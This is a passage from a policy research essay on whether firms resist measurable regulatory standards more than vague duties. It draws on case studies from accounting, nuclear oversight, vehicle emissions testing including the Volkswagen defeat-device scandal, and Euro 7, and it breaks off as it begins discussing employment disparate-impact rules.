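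The survey covers only attempts that auditors at one firm noticed and remembered. It therefore cannot establish whether precise standards lead to more manipulation in total, because auditors may not have recognized a well-structured transaction as an attempt. It does show that managers game both precise and imprecise standards and adapt their technique to each.

SEC staff used merger accounting to show how a small difference could change a deal's treatment. Merging companies could use a method called pooling of interests only if the deal met twelve criteria. Many preferred this method because it tended to flatter later profits. One company had to acquire at least 90 percent of the other through an exchange of stock, so a deal for 89 percent could not qualify. Issuing a single share of restricted stock to an employee at the wrong time could also disqualify a deal. The staff described such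 tests as a roadmap for avoiding the purpose of a standard. They also argued that the tests made companies only appear comparable, because nearly identical deals on either side of a threshold received very different accounting.

This matters for the exposure hypothesis because firms may have little reason to fear a very measurable standard if they can easily adjust the quantity it measures. A finance department can usually decide before signing a lease whether it will meet the lease test. A carmaker has much less control over exhaust emissions, unless it manipulates the test.

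### What finance chiefs say they want

None of this evidence shows which form of standard companies prefer. Executives might report cautiously under a vague standard because they dislike it and are nervous, or because they find it reasonable and follow it in good faith.

In a survey summarised in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Earnings Quality* (2012), chief financial officers said they would like standard setters to issue fewer rules and to bring US GAAP and IFRS together. Half thought the American system gave them too little discretion, while 29 percent thought it gave them too much. About 81 percent believed that companies had less discretion than 20 years earlier. The complaint was fairly mild, though, with an average answer of about -1 on a scale from -10 (too little discretion) to 10 (too much). Officers of private companies averaged slightly above zero.

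A Grant Thornton survey of more than 200 finance chiefs and senior comptrollers, reported in CFO's *Principles vs. Practices*, found that a slim majority thought principles-based standards would be better than the American system. But only a quarter agreed with the SEC's decision to let foreign companies listed in the United States report under IFRS without reconciling their accounts to US GAAP. Few of the respondents' companies had experience preparing accounts under IFRS.

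These answers seem to conflict with Grant Thornton's tax survey, in which most businesses wanted clearer guidance. This may be because different people interpret vague terms in the two fields. In tax, an official who can impose a penalty decides what a vague term means. In accounting, the company proposes an answer, and it is up to an auditor paid by the company to object. The control hypothesis predicts this difference in survey answers, but the exposure hypothesis does not. But the surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

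Detailed accounting rules also seem to attract fewer lawsuits, which gives companies a practical reason to like them. In *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation*, Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler studied shareholder class actions alleging violations of US GAAP. According to the trade magazine CFO, they compared suits filed between 1996 and 2005 with 84 restatements, or corrections of published accounts, that had not led to a suit. They scored each standard on its bright lines, exceptions, implementation guidance and level of detail. Companies were less likely to be sued when the standard they had violated was more rules-based, but the form of the standard was not associated with how the suits ended.

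Donelson and colleagues found that breaches of detailed rules were associated with fewer lawsuits than breaches of broad principles. One would expect the opposite if firms resist numbers because a breach is hard to dispute. The reason may be that breaking a detailed rule looks like a technical mistake, while a bad judgement under a broad principle looks like an attempt to mislead investors. The association may have other causes, though, since rules-based standards often cover different kinds of transactions.

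Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler later studied why some American accounting standards become more rules-based than others. *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP* (2016) tested five explanations: litigation risk, regulators' wish to limit opportunism, complexity, how common a transaction is and the age of the standard. Litigation risk and complexity had the most consistent relationship with rules-based features. This is consistent with companies and auditors asking for bright lines as protection, and Schantl and Wagenhofer's review of earlier research describes two ways that could happen. Industries lobby for treatments that suit them, and auditors and others ask for less judgement because judgement brings legal risk. However, Donelson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, because political and market forces shape the standards. Regulators may also have added detail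 without anybody asking.

SEC staff recorded a related worry among companies and auditors that agencies might reject judgements made in good faith. The staff thought people overstated the danger of litigation, and that a company could reduce it by documenting its reasons and disclosing its method. Still, the worry suggests that companies asking for principles-based standards want discretion for themselves but don't want the regulator to be free to disagree later.

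Comment letters would be better evidence of preference than surveys, but researchers do not seem to have sorted them by whether the company wanted a more or less precise standard. The closest work, *Comments That Count*, used a language model to help analyse whether letters on governance rules took management's side. It found that the public companies sending pro-management letters often already had weaker governance. If the same holds for safety rules, the firms that write most often may be those with the most to hide, and their letters would be a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Researchers could use the same method to study precision with fairly little effort.

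### Whether legal form predicts lobbying

In *Politics beyond institutional design*, Cezar (2024) studied lobbying on US trade agreements after ratification, when agencies still had to decide how to carry them out. Cezar searched more than six million US lobbying disclosures from 1999 to 2022 for references to each agreement. The search produced 1,435 observations, each recording one organisation lobbying on one agreement in a given year.

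Two features of the implementing laws are relevant here. Cezar measured complexity by counting words that introduce a separate instruction, such as "if", "up to" and "shall", using a dictionary of 650 words and phrases. Binding force was the share of a law's words that express obligation or prohibition, such as "must" and "prohibited". Neither feature predicted how many lobbying reports an organisation filed. For spending, the results depended on the statistical model:

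| Feature of the implementing law | Extra spending per 1 percent increase, no year or sector controls | Same, with year and sector controls |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 2.8 percent | 1.6 percent, not statistically significant |
| Binding force | 3.7 percent | 2.2 percent, not statistically significant |

Among the half of organisations that spent most on trade lobbying, complexity predicted spending more reliably, with increases between 1.3 and 2.1 percent. Cezar suggests that complicated laws give well-funded groups more points to influence. Even this result calls for caution, because the United States has only a little over a dozen trade agreements, so the 1,435 observations cover few distinct laws. Complexity and binding force were also so closely correlated that Cezar had to test them separately.

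More importantly, neither feature is the same as measurability. A law can contain many conditions without specifying what any of them requires, and "shall act reasonably" counts as binding although it is vague. Lobbying expenditure also isn't the same as resistance, since a company may pay lobbyists to support a provision or get it clarified.

In Cezar's case study of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, companies did something like the latter. American business groups had long opposed labour provisions backed by trade sanctions, but were less and less able to keep them out of agreements. After this agreement passed, the US trade representative's office published guidelines on who could file a labour complaint, what it had to contain and the deadlines for reviewing it. Because the guidelines were not binding, Cezar expected businesses to have little reason to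 risk their reputations by commenting publicly, but business associations did comment. Cezar links their comments to large firms with production in Mexico that wanted more certainty about how complaints would work. This favours the certainty hypothesis, although the firms had already lost the argument over whether sanctions should exist.

### Which firms ask for stricter rules

Some firms want more regulation. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) explains this with a model in which a regulation adds a fixed cost. If a new safety rule costs every firm $1 million a year, a firm that earns $100 million can easily pay it, but a firm that earns $500,000 has to close, and its customers go to the surviving firms. Large firms may therefore gain from a rule that raises their own costs, much as Buchanan and Tullock's steelmakers gained from a quota.

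Macedoni and Weinberger tried to work out whether each of 127,850 lobbying reports by public companies favoured stricter or looser regulation. They read 3,086 of the reports themselves, trained a classifier on them and applied it to the rest. Larger firms were more likely to favour stricter rules, especially in concentrated industries, while firms with heavy debts or a lot of fixed capital were more likely to oppose them. But size had a very small effect. In their preferred specification, doubling a firm's sales raised its probability of supporting stricter rules by about a tenth of a percentage point. Market share mattered more, and an extra ten percentage points of it raised that probability by roughly two points.

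The classification also looks doubtful. About 79 percent of the hand-read reports with a clear position supported stricter regulation, compared with around 97 percent of those the classifier labelled. Macedoni and Weinberger found that ExxonMobil supported stricter regulation in every case where they could determine its position, which will surprise people who have followed climate policy. Companies probably prefer to support regulation in writing and oppose it in meetings. If so, the data can still help explain which firms support regulation publicly, but they are a poor measure of how much opposition there is.

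Asking officials avoids part of this problem, because they hear what companies say in private. INTEREURO researchers held 95 interviews at the European Commission about 70 proposed EU laws. Officials placed each group's position on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the strongest support for strict regulation. Firms that had signed the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, wanted stricter laws than other firms or industry associations did, but less strict laws than citizens' groups did.

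Small firms seem to struggle more with open-ended duties. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a UK government paper, reports concerns that smaller firms did either too much or too little under broad goals, often with help from a growing industry of compliance consultants. This matches Kaplow's argument that each firm has to pay to find out what an open-ended standard requires. Decker also found that some businesses mistook a move to broad goals for a sign of lax enforcement. Vague standards may therefore appeal to firms partly because they guess that regulators will enforce them less strictly.

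None of these studies isolates measurability. Cezar measured complexity and binding force, while the work on firm size and on the Global Compact measured strictness. The accounting experiments varied precision, but they recorded what executives reported, not whether executives would have opposed the standard. A direct test would ask firms to choose between a numerical standard and a broad duty, after telling them that both would cost the same and be inspected equally often. This would be easier to run than most experiments in this field.

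### A broad duty that business defeated

Two American safety cases seem to contradict the claim that companies fight numerical standards and accept vague duties. In one, employers helped defeat a broad ergonomics rule that they attacked partly for being vague. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, issued the rule in November 2000 to prevent injuries from lifting, repetitive motion and awkward postures. Once a worker in a risky job reported a qualifying injury, the employer had to set up a programme to analyse the job, train workers and control the hazards or reduce them as far as feasible.

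Business groups argued that employers could not know when they had done enough. They had a point, because people vary greatly in how much lifting or typing they can do without injury, and scientists could not give a single safe level for every job. In March 2001, Congress repealed OSHA's rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent regulations by a simple majority. The Senate voted 56 to 44 and the House 223 to 206. This was the first successful use of the law, which also barred OSHA from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation.

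However, employers objected to more than the rule's vagueness. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost them $4.5 billion a year, and some industry estimates were around $100 billion. Employers also objected to paying injured workers up to 90 percent of their earnings for up to 90 days off work, which they said interfered with state compensation systems. Their opposition also predated the text. In the mid-1990s, Congress had repeatedly used spending bills to stop OSHA from issuing any ergonomics rule.

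The final rule was also more precise than the 1999 proposal. OSHA had added a screening test with figures for weights, repetitions and hours. It had also added technical tools that worked much like a safe harbour, since employers could use them to show that they had reduced a hazard far enough. If vagueness had been the main objection, these changes should have reduced the opposition, but business groups continued to demand repeal.

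Washington State's own ergonomics rule, adopted in 2000, relied much more on numbers than the fairly broad federal programme did. It treated working with the hands above the head for more than two hours a day as a reason to examine a job, and more than four hours as a hazard. Business groups fought this rule too. Builders led a campaign for a ballot initiative to repeal it, which voters passed in 2003. Employers thus opposed both the federal programme and the state rule, as the cost hypothesis predicts.

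The federal repeal left in place an even vaguer requirement, the general duty of American employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can apply this duty to ergonomic injuries, but it has to prove in each case that the hazard was recognised and serious and that a feasible remedy existed, so it has cited few employers in this way. Business groups objected far less to this duty than to the rule they had called vague. Their behaviour resembles that of the firm in the earlier worked example, which preferred an open-ended standard once the chance of punishment was low enough.

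### Ratings that the nuclear industry wanted to replace

The nuclear case is harder to reconcile with the exposure hypothesis. Decker notes that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry concluded that regulation had produced "rule-following automatons". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to grade each plant's overall performance soon afterwards. By the 1990s, its managers were giving each plant separate scores, from 1 (superior) to 3 (acceptable), for operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. They also kept a watch list of troubled plants.

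Nuclear plant owners complained that the grades they received from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were subjective and inconsistent. Investors and state utility regulators paid attention to the grades, and an owner who disagreed with one had no formula to check. In 1998, under pressure from the industry and from senators who threatened its budget, the NRC suspended the grades. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had proposed a system based on numerical indicators, and the NRC adopted a version of it for all plants in April 2000.

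Plants now report indicators every quarter, and the NRC publishes each result as green, white, yellow or red. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. More than 3 turns it white, more than 6 yellow and more than 25 red. Inspectors still visit, and they rate the problems they find with the same colours, based partly on how much each problem raises the estimated risk of damage to the reactor core.

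The industry had thus asked for its results to be more measurable and more public. The change is also close to the comparison described in the first section, in which a regulator replaces a broad judgement with numbers that most firms already meet. The NRC based the boundary between green and white largely on the industry's record in the mid-1990s, so that only unusually poor results would cross it. Owners preferred the numbers when strictness stayed roughly constant for most plants.

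That counts against the exposure hypothesis, but the certainty and control hypotheses can both explain it. Owners gained predictable results and considerable influence over the measurements, because they collect the data themselves and their trade association maintains the manual on how to count each event, which the NRC reviews and endorses. Plants with good results could also expect less additional inspection. A white indicator brings closer attention from the regulator but isn't a violation, so these numbers mainly determine when the government will intervene, rather than what a plant must legally achieve.

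Resistance shifted to particular measurements. Some in the industry objected to counting manual shutdowns, because an operator worried about the indicator might hesitate to start one. Owners have also spent considerable effort disputing whether an inspection finding should be green or white, since a white finding brings extra inspections. The calculations behind these findings depend on assumptions about equipment and human error, which owners can often dispute.

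The indicators were also easy to pass. In the first several years, fewer than 1 percent of the reported results fell outside green. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The plant's indicators had all been green. None of them measured corrosion of the lid, and the owner had put off the inspections and cleaning that would have revealed it.

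## Vehicle emissions tests

A carmaker cannot legally sell a new model in the United States if it misses an exhaust limit, whereas a nuclear plant that misses one of its indicators gets more inspections. Carmakers have lobbied against these limits, sued over them, repeatedly asked for delays and sometimes cheated on the tests. This history is probably the best evidence for the claim that industry resists measurable standards, although much of the resistance seems to have been to how strict the limits were, when they took effect and how regulators measured emissions, rather than to having a numerical limit.

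### Limits that officials could adjust

The first federal law on car exhaust, passed in 1965, set no emission limits. Congress left them to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who had to give "appropriate consideration to technological feasibility and economic costs". According to EBSCO, the industry opposed any programme that might raise costs and reduce sales, and called for more research. If companies like flexible criteria, carmakers should have welcomed the law. President Johnson's administration did come to support it once the department had flexibility over limits and deadlines. Van Orden, in *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, adds that carmakers publicly called exhaust an urban problem that did not merit costly national controls, although in retrospect they clearly preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state ones.

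The Secretary soon used this power to set numerical limits. From the 1968 model year, the exhaust of a car with a large engine could contain no more than 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. So although the law gave officials flexibility in choosing the limits, carmakers still faced specific numbers.

California had adopted numerical limits earlier, and carmakers resisted those in private. Ate Up With Motor's timeline *Before the Muskie Act* quotes internal memos that a federal grand jury later obtained. In January 1964, engineers on a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association agreed to try to delay compliance until the 1967 models. Two months later, the committee's secretary advised members to avoid the subject for a while because the problem might "go away". California then approved four devices from outside suppliers, which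 triggered the requirement a year before the carmakers' target, and the carmakers announced that they could equip most of their 1966 cars.

Chrysler's engineers had found in 1962 that fairly cheap engine adjustments would meet California's limits, so expense alone does not explain the delay. Other members of the association criticised Chrysler for wanting to test the adjustments on production cars. The companies seem to have worried that one firm's progress would force the rest to follow. The Justice Department sued the companies in 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

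### The limits of 1970

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress itself decided how much new cars had to cut emissions, instead of leaving the decision to officials. Cars in the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 percent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, had to fall by 90 percent from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted these cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

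The numerical limit that a 90 percent cut produces depends on the test. The 1970 limits were 2.2 grams of hydrocarbons and 23 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, so a 90 percent cut on the same test would have given limits of 0.22 and 2.3. The new limits were higher because the EPA had switched to a method that captured exhaust more accurately, and the same cars gave higher readings on it. The new hydrocarbon limit was nearly double the 0.22 grams, though in principle cars had to be just as clean.

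Carmakers lobbied hard against the bill and told Congress that they could not meet its limits. A year earlier, in November 1969, industry leaders had told a White House council that stricter limits proposed for 1975 were technologically feasible, as long as existing limits stayed unchanged until then. Those proposed limits, however, were looser than the bill's. The Nixon administration had planned cuts close to 90 percent for 1980, and Congress brought them forward by five years.

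Not everyone opposed the 1970 law. Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, spoke in favour of it, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. Myers argued that individual buyers would not pay extra for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market. Companies that made emission controls stood to gain from the law. MECA, their trade association, says in *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* that lawmakers knew the necessary technology did not exist and set the limits to force companies to develop it.

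### Requests for more time

Congress allowed manufacturers to ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. A manufacturer had to have tried in good faith to meet the limits and had to show that effective technology was not available. The findings of a National Academy of Sciences study could not contradict that claim, and the suspension had to be essential to the public interest. Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five applications in May.

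Four of the companies sued. The court's opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) shows how little a precise limit had settled. Carmakers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had been on the road for the full 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore predicted each company's results with a formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

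Suppose a car emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile after 4,000 miles. The EPA's average factor for how emissions from Ford's cars changed with age was 0.80, which implied that the car would get cleaner and emit 0.24 grams, well within the limit of 0.41. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5, which implied that the car would emit 0.75 grams and clearly fail. Two competent outsiders could easily agree on whether a finished car passed, but not on whether the industry could build one in time.

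In February 1973 the court sent the case back to the EPA because the agency had not shown that its method was reliable. The judges thought that one more year of the old limits would do fairly little environmental harm, while wrongly refusing a suspension could cost many jobs. They also doubted that the government would close down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. They thought the EPA would probably relax the new limits at the last minute if a big company failed to meet them in 1974.

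Relaxing the limits late would have hurt whichever company had prepared best. Ford was ahead of General Motors in pollution control, but cars with stronger controls tended to accelerate more slowly and use more fuel. Ford might have retooled its factories to meet the limits, then had to compete with better-performing General Motors cars that did not meet them. Even a company that could comply might want a delay because it did not trust the government to enforce the limits on its rivals.

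The court accepted only some of the industry's arguments. It rejected General Motors' view that technology had to already exist in 1972 to count as available, and it denied the companies a general right to cross-examine witnesses.

The EPA granted the suspension in April 1973 and set temporary limits. Ruckelshaus wanted manufacturers to gain experience with catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust by chemical reaction, on cars sold in California before fitting them nationwide. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) records what the companies had proposed instead:

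| Limit for new cars, grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28.0 |
| EPA's temporary national limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| Ford's proposal for California | 1.2 | 17.0 |
| EPA's temporary limits for California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| General Motors' proposal for California | 0.76 | 5.7 |
| Original 1975 limits | 0.41 | 3.4 |

General Motors wanted a much more lenient certification procedure in return for its numbers, which look surprisingly strict. Ruckelshaus said this made the numbers hard to compare with the others. California required 90 percent of cars coming off the production line to meet its limits, which made them stricter than federal limits with the same numbers.

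Congress postponed the limits again in 1974 during the oil crisis, and carmakers then asked for another year, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). The EPA agreed in March 1975, partly because of new evidence that catalysts could emit sulphuric acid. In *Statement by the President* (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975), Ford said he had asked Congress to modify the limits so that cars could become 40 percent more fuel-efficient within four years. A draft bill in the White House files would have kept the temporary 1975–76 limits through the 1981 model year. The 1977 amendments delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits until 1981, and raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

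### The number, its level or its date

Carmakers mostly asked for looser limits and later deadlines. Before the court case, Ford had proposed national limits of about half the 1974 levels. Neither Ford nor General Motors proposed replacing the limits with a general duty to build reasonably clean cars. In the end, the industry mainly got more time. Two of the three limits took effect at their original level, five or six years late. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* notes that Congress kept the same basic approach to pollution control.

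These requests are not conclusive, because companies that face a fixed number in law have little to gain from campaigning for a vague standard. Their main argument, that the limits were infeasible, also supported the kind of judgement the 1960s law had allowed. Even so, the cost hypothesis fits the record better than the exposure hypothesis. Chrysler was much more pessimistic about catalysts than Ford and General Motors, and opposed using them on 1975 cars. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell engines that could beat the limits without a catalyst.

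The same manufacturers fought a safety rule just as fiercely. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) compares the emissions limits with a rule that effectively required airbags, which regulators defined by the injuries to a dummy in a 30 mph crash. Both were measurable and both required expensive new technology, so the comparison can't separate the effect of measurability from that of cost. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that the industry typically opposes emissions rules as expensive, infeasible or economically damaging, and that their effect on vehicle prices has often been modest.

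Fixed limits probably made resistance easier to see. Under the flexible law, carmakers could try to influence officials in private, as they had in California. After 1970 they had to file applications, hand over test data and testify in public. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* points out that the 1969 settlement had also banned them from sharing research on emission controls, so the suspension hearings became an important source of information about what each company could do. Some of the apparent increase in resistance after 1970 may therefore come from having more evidence of it.

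### How a laboratory test works

Regulators test cars on a set of rollers called a chassis dynamometer so that every car faces the same conditions. The car stays in place while its driven wheels turn the rollers, which resist about as much as air and road friction would. A driver matches the required speed shown on a screen at each second, and equipment collects the exhaust. Dividing the weight of each pollutant by the distance driven gives grams per mile.

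A test cycle is the sequence of speeds a car follows during an emissions test. A panel of the carmakers' association developed California's first cycle, which had eleven stages. In 1969 federal officials recorded real city driving to create a new cycle, which lasts just under 23 minutes, covers 7.5 miles and never exceeds 57 mph. The old European cycle was even gentler, with smooth acceleration and long stretches at constant speed.

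A fixed, published cycle makes results comparable, but it also tells engineers exactly when a car has to be clean. They can calibrate the engine to run cleanly at the speeds and temperatures in the test and save fuel or protect parts elsewhere. The engine's computer can often recognise the test itself, because the wheels turn while the steering wheel does not, and because the speeds match a known pattern. (Banks have a similar opportunity if regulators publish the models behind a stress test.)

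American regulators have known since the 1970s that vehicles can pass emissions tests and still pollute more on the road, and they ban "defeat devices", parts or software that weaken emission controls in normal driving. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion after the EPA accused them of using software that let engines pass the laboratory test but emit more nitrogen oxides during steady motorway driving. Legal optimisation for tests can also make official results differ from real-world performance. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption of new European cars grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to 42 percent in 2015.

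A test that measures only some pollutants can also miss increases in others. Early Californian controls reduced hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but officials found that the controls increased nitrogen oxides, which had no limit yet. The improvement in manufacturers' test results therefore greatly overstated the reduction in smog.

### Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. It expected low emissions and hoped to use the results to press for cleaner diesels in Europe. The engineers put portable analysers in the cars and drove them through California. The American limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted about 15 to 35 times that amount and a Volkswagen Passat about 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within the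 limit.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that the updated cars still polluted too much on the road. When regulators indicated that they would not approve its 2016 diesels, the company admitted to installing software that detected when a car was being tested and turned up the emission controls. The EPA announced the violation in September 2015. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, and the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

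Volkswagen marketed its diesels as clean while cheating on emissions tests, so its resistance to the limit was covert. In its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the stricter American limit and attract enough customers. Meeting the limit was too expensive, and cheating looked cheaper than lobbying or leaving the market.

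Volkswagen's cars technically met the emissions limit because they passed the official laboratory test. But they broke the ban on defeat devices, which is less precise because someone has to decide what counts as normal driving and whether a manufacturer had a good technical reason for the software. Without that broader ban, manufacturers could have got around the precise limit, though road measurements made Volkswagen's failure almost impossible to dispute.

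Other manufacturers' cars also polluted far more on the road than in official tests. In 2016 the UK government published tests of 37 diesel models. The newest generation averaged about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against a limit of 80. The government found no sign of Volkswagen-style software in other companies' cars, but many reduced their emission controls in cool weather. European law allowed this where it protected the engine from damage, and carmakers interpreted this open-ended exception broadly to avoid the numerical limit. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against software that kept the controls fully working only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres, conditions that much of Europe does not meet for most of the year.

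### Europe moves the test to the road

European officials had been working on a road test since 2011, because their own measurements showed that diesel cars were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. In the test, a technician fits a portable analyser to the tailpipe and drives in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway. Each trip is different, so engineers can't tune a car to one known pattern.

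The dispute was over the conformity factor, the number by which regulators multiply the laboratory limit to set the limit for road tests. The European Commission proposed an initial factor of about 1.6. Carmakers wanted a higher factor and more time, and in October 2015, a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke, national governments settled on 2.1 at first and 1.5 later. In February 2016 the European Parliament rejected an objection to these factors by 323 votes to 317.

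Under the first factor, a diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre may emit up to 80 × 2.1 = 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road. Over 15,000 kilometres a year, that comes to about 2.5 kilograms instead of 1.2.

| Applies to new models from | Conformity factor | Diesel, limit 80 mg/km | Petrol, limit 60 mg/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 | 126 |
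| January 2020, as first agreed | 1.5 | 120 | 90 |
| January 2020, as later revised | 1.43 | 114 | 86 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 | 66 |

Part of this margin had a technical justification. Portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory equipment, and the factor of 1.5 was meant to cover only this error. Baker and Raskolnikov's analysis of noisy tests implies that firms would object to such error even if they accepted the limit. But the factor of 2.1 also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. As the equipment improved, the Commission reduced the allowance for error to 10 percent.

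Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court, arguing that the factors prevented them from restricting polluting cars. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to set the factors. Parliament and governments had set the limit at 80 milligrams by law, and the Commission had in effect changed it by allowing 168 on the road. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the cities were not directly affected and so had no right to sue. It did not decide whether the factors were lawful.

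### The dispute over Euro 7

Carmakers again fought over measurement when the Commission proposed the next standards, Euro 7, in November 2022. The proposal lowered the nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars from 80 to 60 milligrams per kilometre but left the limit for petrol cars at 60. It also widened the range of temperatures, driving styles and trips in which a car had to comply, and shortened the time manufacturers had to prepare.

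The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) objected to the cost and also attacked the test conditions as unrealistic. A study it commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics put direct costs at about €1,900 for a petrol car and €2,600 for a diesel, four to ten times the Commission's estimates. The study arrived at the petrol figure even though the main nitrogen oxide limit for those cars would not have changed. The test conditions account for only part of that figure, because it also included other pollutants and new monitoring equipment, and ACEA had an obvious interest in a high estimate. Still, testing under a wider range of conditions can make an unchanged limit considerably stricter.

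Eight governments, including those of France and Italy, opposed new exhaust rules in 2023, and the final law largely kept the existing exhaust limits and test conditions for cars. Lawmakers added rules on tyre wear, minimum durability for electric car batteries, and limits on brake particles, set at 7 milligrams per kilometre for most brakes. Industry thus accepted several new numerical requirements while avoiding an expensive change to the existing exhaust test.

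### Requests for one national standard

American carmakers have repeatedly asked for a binding numerical standard, as long as there is only one. After California won permission to set its own limits, they complained about having to build different cars for different markets. In the 1990s, manufacturers agreed to meet limits stricter than the federal ones under the National Low Emission Vehicle programme, which was optional to join but binding on companies that did. Lee and colleagues explain that in return the EPA offered them stable rules and aligned federal and Californian requirements.

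Something similar happened in 2009, when ten carmakers supported President Obama's plan for national limits on greenhouse gases and dropped lawsuits against California's. Both deals count against the claim that firms resist standards because they are numerical. But the alternative in each case was several numerical standards, so the deals show that companies value uniformity, not whether they would choose a numerical standard over a broad duty.

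The 2009 consensus broke down when the Trump administration tried to end California's authority to set its own emissions limits. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California on limits stricter than those the administration wanted, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the administration in court. All seven said they wanted a single national standard, but they disagreed about how strict it should be and whether California or the administration was likely to win.

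### The rules in 2026

In the United States, the industry has recently gained looser limits on greenhouse gases. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling California's permission to require growing sales of electric cars. The main carmakers' association had asked Congress to cancel it. A tax law in July reduced the fines for missing fuel-economy targets to zero but left the targets in place. In February 2026 the EPA repealed all its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles, along with the scientific finding that had required them. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal, which did not affect the limits on smog-forming exhaust.

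Tesla had urged the EPA to keep the greenhouse-gas rules. It sells only electric cars and earned large sums by selling credits to companies that missed their targets, so a strict numerical limit helped its business, much as Buchanan and Tullock would have expected.

The EU started to apply Euro 7 on 29 November 2026. The standard focuses on brakes, tyres and batteries and does not tighten carbon limits on exhaust (Euronews, *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes*, 2026). It applies to new types of vehicle first and to all new cars later (Heute, *Neue Reifen-, Abgas- und Bremsregeln für alle Autos*, 2026).

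European carmakers' bigger fight is now over carbon dioxide. A 2023 law would cut the average emissions of new cars to zero from 2035. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90 percent cut instead, with manufacturers offsetting the remaining 10 percent through low-carbon steel and cleaner fuels. In November, *EU states oppose Franco-German car emissions pact* (Vimal, 2026) reported that France and Germany had pushed for more leniency and that other member states objected. *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* (Durán, 2026) reported that the European Parliament planned to vote in December on easing the limits. On 7 December, *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (Euronews, 2026) described plans to drop the offsetting requirement too.

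ACEA has campaigned for more flexibility, saying that demand for electric cars and the supply of charging points are growing too slowly. Volvo Cars and Polestar, which had already invested heavily in electric models, asked the EU in 2025 to keep its zero-emissions target.

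## Disparate-impact rules in employment

Rules against job discrimination, though not safety standards, let us compare employers' resistance to a numerical test with their resistance to a vague duty. The history of exhaust limits does not allow this comparison, since carmakers faced numerical limits and argued over how strict those should be. American employers have faced both kinds of rule since 1978. Federal agencies have used a simple ratio to decide whether a hiring practice needs a justification, and courts have used an open-ended test to decide whether the justification is good enough.

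Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can violate this law without meaning to discriminate, if a neutral practice excludes one group far more than another and the employer cannot justify it. For example, a fire department that requires recruits to lift 50 kilograms will turn away more women than men, which may be unlawful unless firefighters need to lift that much.

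### A vague defence and a simple ratio

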